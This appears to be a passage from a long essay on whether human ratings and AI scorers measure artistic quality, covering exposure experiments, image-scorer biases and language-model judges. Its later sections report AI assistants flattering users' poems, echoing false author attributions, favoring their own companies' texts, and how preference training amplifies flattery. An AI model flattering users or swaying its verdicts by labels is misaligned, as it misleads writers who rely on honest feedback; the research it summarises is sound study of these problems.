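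But the experts also treated the explanation as a fault, and that judgment could reflect fashion. They faulted texts for telling and praised them for having a distinctive voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's history of American writing programs, in which "Show, don't tell" was the slogan of the 1940s and 1950s and "Find your voice" took over in the next two decades. In *Middlemarch*, George Eliot constantly tells her readers what her characters feel and why, and few critics think the novel would be better without these explanations.

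Some of the writers had the same suspicion. One said that MFA programs steer students toward a narrow and slightly strange style, and another compared the uniformity of AI prose to that of MFA programs. All the experts lived in the US and were between 25 and 35. Their agreement fits Bourdieu's view that people with similar social backgrounds tend to have similar tastes.

The fine-tuned imitations offer a little evidence that the experts weren't only rewarding a prestigious style. The experts judged the AI text closer to the original author's style in 81.1% of pairs, but better written in only 62.2%. So in a fair number of pairs, they thought the AI text was closer to an acclaimed author's style and still preferred the other text. This shows that they separated quality from imitation, but not that their idea of quality would hold outside their own generation of writing programs.

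### Does familiarity make people like a work?

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing them. This is called the mere exposure effect. If the effect is strong enough in art, the lasting admiration Hume relied on could partly sustain itself, because each generation would grow up surrounded by the works the previous one admired.

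The psychologist James Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, tested this with 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures. The pictures in each pair shared an artist and had similar dates and subjects. Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for every reproduction of them and found 4,232, in 980 books. Students tended to prefer the picture that appeared in more books, by 58% to 42% in one study, though students in an earlier study had recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children's preferences didn't follow the number of reproductions.

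Quality could still explain these results. Authors may reproduce the better pictures more often, and students may see that they are better while children can't. To test this, Cutting showed students the rarer picture in each of 51 pairs four times over 21 lectures, and the better-known one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. After about eight seconds in total with each rarer picture, the students showed no preference for the better-known ones. They chose them 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that hadn't seen the slides.

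If the students had been responding only to quality, the slides should have made no difference. Cutting concluded that exposure alone explained his results. That goes further than his experiment supports, because he had matched the pictures so closely that there may have been little visible difference in quality between them. Familiarity might affect which of two good Monets people prefer but not be enough to make them prefer a bad painting to a Monet.

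Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, therefore tried the experiment with paintings they considered bad. They compared works by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", with works by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter. According to the University of Leeds' announcement, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part. One group saw some paintings once and others four or five times during classes, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings.

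Students who had repeatedly seen Kinkade's paintings liked them less, but this didn't happen with Millais's paintings. The university announced that liking for Millais had risen, but in a later blog post, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), the researchers said only that it hadn't fallen in the same way. They took the difference as a sign that people respond to quality even when exposure affects them. The difference also fits Hume's remark that showy beauty soon stops pleasing.

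If that is right, it matters for preference data, because a rater who sees each picture only once will judge Kinkade at his most appealing. However, the experiment had only one bad painter. Cutting replied in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* that the researchers would need at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period, to conclude anything about bad art in general. Kinkade and Millais differ in many ways besides merit, and people might tire of glowing cottages for reasons other than quality.

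The researchers considered using Armen Eloyan as another bad painter in a follow-up, but the more they looked at his paintings, the more they liked them. They dropped him, reasoning that if the paintings were bad, they should have liked them less. Choosing bad paintings this way is a more basic problem, because it guarantees the result. The experiment needs an independent judgment of which paintings are bad, and the critics who supply it may themselves be influenced by fashion.

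A more recent experiment also makes it harder to treat falling interest as a sign of bad art. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences of Visual Art*, Smith (2025) showed people abstract paintings repeatedly. Repetition didn't make people like the paintings more or feel more moved by them, and after three repetitions they felt less moved. Unless those paintings were bad too, people's interest can fall just because they get bored.

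Cutting later said he had never denied that quality matters, but had set it aside because he didn't know how to measure it. These experiments seem to leave the role of quality unresolved. Familiarity can influence people's choice between similar works, but there is only limited evidence on whether it can make people like bad ones.

### Does popularity follow quality?

Knowing what others like can also change what people choose. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants could download unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers divided this second group into separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. All the worlds started with the same songs and no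 downloads, so any differences in which songs became hits had to come from chance and from people's influence on one another.

Salganik and colleagues found that stronger social influence made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Songs at the top in quality seldom flopped and those at the bottom seldom became hits, but the success of the rest was hard to predict.

By "quality", they mean how often people downloaded a song without seeing anyone else's choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the songs people like privately also succeed publicly, but not whether people privately prefer better songs. A song could have topped the list because it had a catchy opening.

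In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some of their 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs tended to regain their popularity.

This is a problem for any model trained on public votes. Reddit's readers can see which stories are already popular, and the vote totals don't show how many of a story's votes it got because it was ahead. Paid annotators who work alone don't see other people's votes. Their choices are more like those of the participants who saw only the songs, so they are better evidence of what people like, although ease and familiarity can still influence what they choose.

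### When does averaging help?

Averaging many people's ratings removes some errors and keeps others. Suppose each reader's rating of a poem is the sum of three things:

rating = q + b + e

Here q is the poem's true quality, b is a bias that all the readers share, and e is the reader's private error, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of σ. If the private errors are independent, the typical error in the average of n ratings is

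√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose each reader's private error is typically 2 points on a ten-point scale, and all readers also overrate this poem by 1 point because it is easy to read. One reader's rating is then typically off by 2.2 points, the average of 100 readers by 1.02, and the average of a million readers still by about 1.

Many of the accidents that make individual ratings unreliable are private errors. Smith found that people felt more moved by paintings that brought back personal memories. These memories raise the ratings of different paintings for different viewers, so their effects mostly cancel in a large group. A preference for writing that is easy to read doesn't cancel if nearly everyone has it. Such a shared bias doesn't change the order of two poems if it raises both ratings equally, but it can put the worse poem first if that poem is much easier to read.

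Adding voters makes a majority more accurate if each voter is more likely to choose the better work, and less accurate if each is more likely to choose the worse one. If each of 101 independent readers has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two poems, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But suppose the better poem is difficult and its rival is charming on a first reading, so that each reader has only a 40% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will then be right about 2% of the time.

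Now suppose one pair in five is of this second kind. A single reader will be right in 56% of all pairs, and the majority in 79%. A developer who had the true answers would see a large improvement from using the majority's votes. But a model trained on those votes would learn to misjudge nearly all the difficult poems, with more confidence than any single reader could justify.

Averaging readers' ratings to estimate quality assumes that there is a true quality they can misjudge. Where ratings differ because of taste, as Leder and colleagues found for much of people's response to abstract art, averaging only gives a better estimate of the group's average taste, which may not match anyone's in the group. If half the readers give a poem 10 and the other half give it 2, the average is 6, though no reader rated it 6.

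Influence makes averaging less useful too, because it turns one person's mistake into everyone's. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 voters are worth about nine, and no number of voters can be worth more than ten.

The same formula applies to experts. Replacing the public with MFA-trained writers may remove the bias toward easy reading, but it introduces any biases the writers learned together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 100 of them are about as informative as three independent critics. A developer would do better to hire ten critics who differ in training, age and country, provided that each is about as good a judge and that they don't all share some other prejudice.

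## What do image-scoring models reward?

An image scorer is a reward model for pictures. Developers use its score as a measure of how good an image is or how much people will like it. Researchers have examined these models more closely than story-scoring models, and their audits show how quality scores can come to reflect a preference for tidy street scenes or pretty faces.

### How an image scorer works

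Most scorers start from a network already trained to convert images into long lists of numbers, called features. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Developers then train the scorer to turn those features into one number, using people's ratings of images or their choices between pairs of images.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which the nonprofit LAION released in 2022, was trained on ratings from 1 to 10 and scores an image without using the prompt. PickScore was trained on choices between pairs of images. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected these choices for *Pick-a-Pic* through a website where people typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the one they preferred. PickScore scores each image by comparing its features with those of the prompt. The gap between the two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer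 one image to the other, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, counting ties as half right. The LAION predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing. The researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger wanted from a prompt, scored 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but predicting users' choices well doesn't show that PickScore judges images better than people do.

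A newer scorer, HPSv3, also learned from pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used 9 to 19 raters for each pair annotated for the paper, and admitted only raters who matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. A pair was used for training only if confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%. Like the agreement rule in *Beyond Correctness*, this threshold leaves out most of the pairs on which raters were closely divided.

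Developers use scorers in three ways:

- They filter training data. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images that the LAION predictor had scored highly.
- They rank generators by the average score of their images.
- They steer a generator's output, either by keeping the highest-scoring of several images or by adjusting the generator to produce images that score higher.

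### Whose taste is in the LAION predictor?

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the predictor's ratings to three datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
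| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Fifty people supplied 87% of the ratings for the AI images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, decided how to combine the datasets by looking at the results and following what he called his subjective taste.

LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 scored 6.5 or more, a threshold that researchers often use for high quality. Captions mentioning women were more common in this top group than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Taylor and colleagues counted words in captions, so we can't tell whether the predictor responds to women themselves or to the kinds of photograph whose captions mention them.

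Taylor and colleagues also scored about 330,000 artworks. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian work did. They describe this as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes.

Median scores by museum department suggest that the type of object matters at least as much. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, 4.29. European sculpture and decorative arts scored 4.72, almost the same as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, at 4.71. The predictor seems to score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. But a developer who uses it as a filter will still discard most images of masks and pots, and therefore much of the art of some cultures.

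The other 81,444 works came from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted cityscapes, 208 scored 6.5 or higher. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Hume might have compared ranking Cortès above Picasso to ranking Ogilby above Milton.

The raters partly explain this, since photographers on a contest site probably admire realistic pictures. Their votes are also a poor measure of general quality, which is how the predictor uses them. Members voted on how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, and photographs on themes like fear tended to get lower votes.

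The predictor learned only from average scores, which don't show how much people disagreed. The AVA dataset includes every vote, and its paper reports that the photographs people disagreed about most were often unconventional.

Still, the largest fault is in how people have used the predictor, which Schuhmann presented as unfinished and asked volunteers to improve. The average vote on a contest site is useful to someone entering the contest, but it was never a good test of whether an image of any kind belongs in a generator's training data.

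### Asking for an ugly picture

Artists sometimes want a picture to be blurred, harsh or unpleasant. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether scorers can recognize a good response to such a request. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions, adding to each a request for two to four "anti-aesthetic" effects, such as poor lighting or a bleak mood. They took the effects from descriptions of bad images in another scorer's rating guide. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and another from its rewrite.

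Each scorer received the rewritten request and both pictures. A large vision model had already labeled which picture fit the request better, and its labels closely matched people's judgments.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | Gave the fitting picture the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
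| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |

CLIP and BLIP only match images with text, so their results show that even small models could understand most of the requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training causes the problem. It clearly can, but PickScore, which was also trained on preferences, did about as well as the chatbot GPT-5 (85.3%), so the type of preference data must matter too.

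The question raters were asked may explain some of the difference. Kirstain's users had written the prompts themselves and presumably wanted the generator to follow them. Ma and colleagues told their raters not to "only consider the text and image correlation" but to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well. Nobody has tested whether the question caused the difference, and the two scorers differ in many other ways.

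Guo and colleagues then tested HPSv3 on real photographs. An AI agent searched AVA for pictures with features such as blur, grain or extreme exposure, and another model kept the 2,928 that looked deliberately anti-aesthetic. For each, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the unusual style. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a request that included the style.

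The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, even though it lacked the requested style. The gap was about 8 points for deliberate blur and 13.2 for the look of damaged film, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.90 means a 99.7% chance that people would prefer the clean picture. HPSv3 also estimates the uncertainty in each score, and accounting for it would lower that probability.

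The experiment compared photographs with generated pictures, so some of the gap may come from the polished look of AI images. However, the gap remained large when the researchers used generators without that look. Comparing clean and blurred photographs of the same subject would be a better test.

The results were similar for emotions. The researchers edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then tested whether scorers picked the face that matched a description of the negative emotion. HPSv3 picked the angry face over the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

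Their most striking example is weaker evidence. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while typical polished AI images score 10 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would put human art tenth on a leaderboard of image generators. But HPSv3 was trained on pairs of images that shared a prompt. Its scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so these comparisons misuse them.

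### Is average appeal a fair target?

A developer could reply that HPSv3 is meant to measure general appeal, and that most people don't like blurred photographs. Guo and colleagues accept that these models do what their makers claim, but think the task itself is a mistake.

The developer's reply works when a request leaves the choice open. If someone asks only for a bicycle against a wall, the picture most people would like is a sensible default. The broad public is also a reasonable standard for a company that wants a poster to please as many people as possible.

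The defense that these models predict public taste fails when the user has asked for something else. A photographer who asks for grain wants the image judged by their own taste, which a forecast of the public's taste doesn't measure. The defense also doesn't justify using the score to claim that one work is better art than another.

The people in Guo and colleagues' study checked which picture matched the request, not which one they liked, so we don't know whether HPSv3 predicts average appeal correctly in these cases. If most viewers who read the request would still choose the clean picture, HPSv3's prediction is correct, and the mistake is applying its score to a user who asked for a grainy one. If most would choose the grainy picture, the prediction is wrong.

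Training a generator on such scores passes the problem on to users. Developers trained DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator, to score highly on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. When asked for an anti-aesthetic picture, about 64% of the time it produced an image no closer to the request than the one it made from the ordinary caption. Flux Krea, whose developers trained it on their own team's taste instead of a general average, did best among the Flux models. But it started from a different version of Flux, so training on the team's taste may not be the reason.

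Another approach is to model each person separately. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users and tests it on 50 of that user's choices that were not used for fitting. This avoids averaging across people, but it still predicts only what each user would pick.

### Attractive faces

A sitter's good looks don't make a portrait better, but raters may find it hard to judge the portrait separately from the sitter. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had made all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the pictures by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was.

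Comparing only the two real photographs in each set removes most differences in technical quality. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked about quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Because people rated attractiveness last, some may have adjusted those ratings to fit their earlier rankings.

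Mannering and colleagues used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard, where generators gain or lose points as people compare their images. When they matched attractive AI faces against less attractive real ones, the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly two in three comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The researchers chose these matchups to show that a leaderboard could be distorted, and they didn't measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard.

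The bias also appears in scorers. The researchers edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as hair color and face shape, and checked which edits went with higher scores. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four of the five preference-trained scorers: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). Editing attractiveness may have changed other features too, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness (0.35) in two sets of real photographs.

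They used CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls, which they describe as not trained on human preferences. Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlations for either. But Taylor and colleagues showed that the LAION predictor did learn from human ratings, so only CLIP is a proper control. Since PickScore and HPSv2.1 were built from versions of CLIP, preference training probably added most of the bias. The LAION predictor's result suggests that training on human ratings doesn't always produce this bias, perhaps because contest voters were judging whole photographs on a theme.

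The bias begins with the raters, and the question they are asked can make it worse. ImageReward had the weakest correlation of the five preference-trained scorers, 0.30. *ImageReward* (2023) reports that its raters had to score each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking it. That may have kept their attention on the picture instead of the person in it. Averaging more raters wouldn't help, because most of them share the bias.

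Because of this bias, steering a generator toward higher scores can make it fail to follow its prompt. When Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its output to raise the HPSv2.1 score, the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When a generator chases the score

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same steering method to look for changes nobody had requested. A generator starts each picture from random noise, and they repeatedly altered that noise to raise the score.

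They began with prompts such as a full-body photo of a woman eating pizza. After optimization for PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as at least mildly sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Kirstain's users had clicked on the images they preferred, so sexual attraction may explain part of the increase. Kant would have said that such pleasure has nothing to do with beauty, but the clicks don't show why users preferred an image. The developers are wrong to treat those clicks as a measure of image quality and then optimize every picture for them.

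To test the effect on race, the researchers searched for noise that produced a non-White subject, such as a Black doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", then optimized the picture for each model's score. A classifier labeled 89.2% of these subjects as White after optimization for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

CLIP wasn't trained on human preferences, so raters can't be responsible for all of the drift. Some of it probably comes from the images and captions that CLIP learned from, or from the generator, which tends to produce certain groups by default. We can't find the raters' share by subtracting CLIP's 36.2% from the other scorers' figures, because the researchers used a different optimization strength for each scorer.

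When the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, far more subjects kept their original race. HPS and ImageReward also ranked pictures of White people highest in sets of similar faces, even when the accompanying text was an insult such as "dishonest". Such a difference in scores, if small, might rarely change which of two pictures wins, but an optimizer can act on it over many steps until the person in the picture has changed.

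Developers can correct a bias once they know about it. Mannering and colleagues adjusted HPSv3's scores to remove the effect of attractiveness, which cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from one generator. Combining scorers can also help when their biases differ. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that HPSv2 favors bright, detailed and vivid pictures, that PickScore has the opposite tendency, and that a combination of nine scorers gave more balanced results. But a combination would still favor attractive faces if most of its scorers do.

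## Do language models judge the work, or the author and the user?

A language model arguably comes closer to Hume's true judge than any person does. It was trained on more poems, novels and reviews than anyone could read in a lifetime, which resembles practice, and it can compare a new poem with thousands of others in seconds. It can detect small patterns of rhythm and diction, as a delicate judge should. It has no friendships or rivalries with the authors. It may not feel pleasure, but it has learned from an enormous record of what pleased other people.

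Freedom from prejudice is probably the weakest part of this case. Training can lead a model to favor the user or the named author, even though the model has no career or friendships to protect. Researchers can check for this by keeping a text the same and changing only what they tell the model about who wrote it or who likes it.

### Praise for the user's own poem

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a user's remarks about a passage changed the feedback from five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on AI-written poems and arguments and on solutions to math problems. Then they asked again, adding a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and had GPT-4 decide which comments were more positive. The assistants were frequently more positive when the user said they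 had written or liked the passage, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

The test measured only the tone of the comments, so it doesn't prove that the assistants rated the poems differently. A good teacher is gentler with a poem's author than with a stranger, but has much less excuse for finding extra faults in a poem after hearing that a student dislikes it.

Sharma and colleagues' other test with poems is harder to explain as tact. They chose 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly, named the wrong poet for each, and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the mistake instead of correcting it. One discussed John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

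Those assistants are long out of date, and the newer evidence on poems is thin. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how positive Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, was about poems. The model scored 46.4%, and one of two prompts meant to discourage flattery lowered that to 28.6%. The poem scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the change probably amounts to five poems. A lower score isn't necessarily better, because a prompt that made the model harsh about everything would also lower it.

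Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tested newer models and tried to separate flattery from deserved praise. They define excess praise as

max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The warranted amount of praise rises with the quality of what the user wrote and falls with the user's expected ability, so a five-year-old deserves more praise for a correct sum than an engineer. Two of the researchers judged which praise was excessive in 1,000 responses, and the team fitted the formula to their judgments. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed with those judgments only moderately, so the exact rates depend on one group's view of what counts as excessive.

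How often language models praise users excessively varies widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 0.3% of its responses about chemistry and 41.9% of those about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its responses about moral reasoning. Judging art is probably more like moral reasoning than chemistry, since it has no answer key.

Vennemeyer and colleagues included meaningless statements that sound profound in their tests, but no artworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having "a poetic, contemplative quality". The human annotators thought the praise was excessive in about a quarter of both models' responses to such statements.

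Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%, and Claude's from 10.0% to 13.9%. Writers ask more or less the same question when they share a draft. Praise for insight, which included originality and nuance, was most often excessive.

The models' praise also varied too little. The warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the tenth of cases that deserved the least praise to 8.12 in the tenth that deserved the most, but GPT-5.4's average praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. A writer could correct for a critic who added two points to every poem's score by subtracting them, but couldn't correct for one who says nearly the same thing about weak and strong work, because the information needed to tell them apart is missing.

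Some models flatter their users more than others. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how far 18 models shifted their stated confidence in a claim toward the user's view. In ordinary conversation, the score was about zero for Claude Fable 5 and +28 for GLM-5.2. The test used claims rather than poems, and a model that resists a user's false belief might still be too kind about the user's sonnet. But the result suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of deference.

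### How preference training can produce flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how preference training can have this effect.

The bias toward the user starts with the raters. Suppose a user shares a weak poem, and before preference training the model flatters the user in 30% of its responses and points out the weakness in the other 70%. Suppose also that raters prefer a flattering response to an honest one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering response then scores log 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the honest one.

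Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. At β = 1, the odds rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, so the model flatters the user 39% of the time. At β = 0.2, the same rater preference multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model flatters the user 76% of the time.

The same calculation reduces flattery if raters prefer honest responses, so the outcome depends on what the reward model has learned. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave a higher average score to responses that agreed with the user than to responses that corrected the mistake. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on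 the rest.

Human preference data shows a similar but modest bias. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to choose truthful responses. Claude 2 already showed some flattery before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it too.

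Feedback on art may be more prone to flattery than factual answers are. A careful rater can look up a fact, but has to judge a poem to know which of two critiques of it is fair. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, though they haven't tested it, that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. If they are right, poets' thumbs-up ratings of comments on their own poems are among the training data most likely to teach models to flatter users.

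Shapira and colleagues propose lowering a response's reward when it agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, in theory, a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the model as little as possible. To apply this to a poem, the developer would have to tell flattery from deserved praise, which requires knowing how good the poem is.

### The name on the work

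In *Exercises in Style*, the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 retell the story in 30 of Queneau's styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version matched each style better, Queneau's (in English translation) or GPT-4's. Some judges saw the versions without author labels, some with the correct labels, and some with the labels swapped.

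| Judges | Chose GPT-4's version, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

People and models both favored whichever text was labeled as human-written, but the effect was two and a half times as large for the models. All 13 models were more biased than the average person. The models showed the same pattern when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't fully explain their bias.

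Relying on a label can be reasonable. If you can't decide between two texts and know that Queneau wrote one of them, his name is some evidence about which is better. This might excuse the models' judgments of the lipogram, a text that avoids the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained the letter nine times. The models chose it 28.9% of the time under its true label and 63.9% under a human label, and GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting" the letter. Language models of that period were bad at working with individual letters, so they may have had little evidence except the label. People chose GPT-4's lipogram less often when it had the human label, although only about 30 people saw each version of the labels.

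That excuse doesn't apply to the Cockney version, where the evidence was easier for a model to read. Queneau's translator spelled out the accent, while GPT-4 mostly added slang such as "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version 23.1% of the time with true labels and 89.7% of the time with swapped labels. Their reasons also changed. With true labels, one model praised the translator's spelling for its "deep commitment" to the accent, but another called it "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped.

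Haverals and Martin then repeated the experiment with 14 models that judged GPT-4's writing and one another's. Swapping the labels reversed the verdict in about a third of cases. When a model made an argument about vocabulary or spelling under both sets of labels, it used the argument to support the opposite verdict about three times in ten, compared with only 9% of the time for arguments about clarity. A writer who gets a detailed and plausible critique therefore can't assume that the reasons in it produced the verdict.

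The judges in these experiments had to pick which text fit a style, not which was better, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested how three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, score the quality of writing. Popov gave them four of his own short texts, including an article about chess and a sample exam answer, and changed only the name in the filename. This moved the scores by about 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten on average.

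The effects on single texts were sometimes larger than the average. Sonnet's average score for one text varied by 0.85 points depending on the filename, when the gap between the texts it scored highest and lowest was only 1.9. The direction was also hard to predict. Gemini gave one text 0.24 points more when the filename said "Chen" instead of "Sergey", but gave another text 0.35 points less with the same change. On 90 AI-written texts, all three models gave slightly higher scores under human names than under the names of AI models.

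We can't directly compare these results with Haverals and Martin's, though they may look much milder. A 0.2-point shift hardly matters to a writer who wants a score out of ten, but it could reverse many choices between two works of nearly equal quality.

Hiding the author's name removes this bias, but a model can still favor prose like its own. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model scored unlabeled stories by people and by AI. It gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, creativity and several other qualities, and its scores differed significantly from people's scores on all 11 qualities in the study. Popov also found that, with no name in the filename, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon favored texts by their own companies' models by 0.34 and 0.55 points, while Sonnet marked its own company's texts down by 0.28.

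A model can therefore be biased against the label "AI" and still prefer the way AI writes. A critic who gives every AI story full marks for originality also can't tell an editor which one is most original.

### Has the model read the poem or its reviews?

A model trained on *Paradise Lost* has also been trained on centuries of praise for it. It could rank Milton above Ogilby by repeating other people's opinions of them, without judging a line of either. A large stock of such opinions is different from the practice Hume asked of critics, which trains them to see what is in a work.

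In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), GPT's version of the horror story "The Monkey's Paw" scored 0.90 for matching the original's theme but only 0.29 for matching its plot. The paper interprets this as a sign that a model was trained on summaries and criticism of a story but did not memorize the story itself. It also found that three models could reproduce almost nothing of the plots of classic Urdu stories, and concluded that the Urdu canon was missing from their training data. This isn't proof, because a model may be unable to reproduce a story it was trained on, but it is a reason to doubt that the models' training data is broad enough for them to compare works from every tradition.

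In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) looked for signs of repetition in DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The model scored 30 passages, from novels by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. It named the author or the work for six passages, all famous literature or journalism. The six included four of the five literary passages, and those four averaged 9.5 out of ten. The model did not name the author or title of the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, and gave it an 8.

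One unrecognized novel is very little evidence, so Moëll also wrote imitations of the five literary authors. The originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. As Moëll points out, the gap doesn't show that the model gave higher scores for fame, because Toni Morrison probably writes better than a researcher imitating her.

Moëll then damaged five famous passages in various ways. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by 0.4 points on average, breaking up the sentences by 2.8, and making all the changes at once by 5.6. Moëll argues that a model that only matched passages to their reputations would have kept giving the damaged versions high scores.

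This rules out the crudest kind of repetition, but memory could still explain much of the result. With simpler words, the opening of Morrison's *Beloved* became "124 was mean", which most people who know the novel would still recognize, and changes of this kind lowered the scores least. With every change at once, it became "The house was bad", which could have come from any book. A model that has memorized the original could also mark down any altered copy for being different, without detecting what makes the original better.

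Better evidence would come from works whose reputation doesn't match their quality. If we removed the names from a weak, little-known poem by a famous poet and an excellent one by a beginner, a model that judges quality should rate the beginner's higher. Critics could also improve a passage in a well-known minor work. The improved version would score higher than the original if the model judges quality, and lower if it relies on memory.

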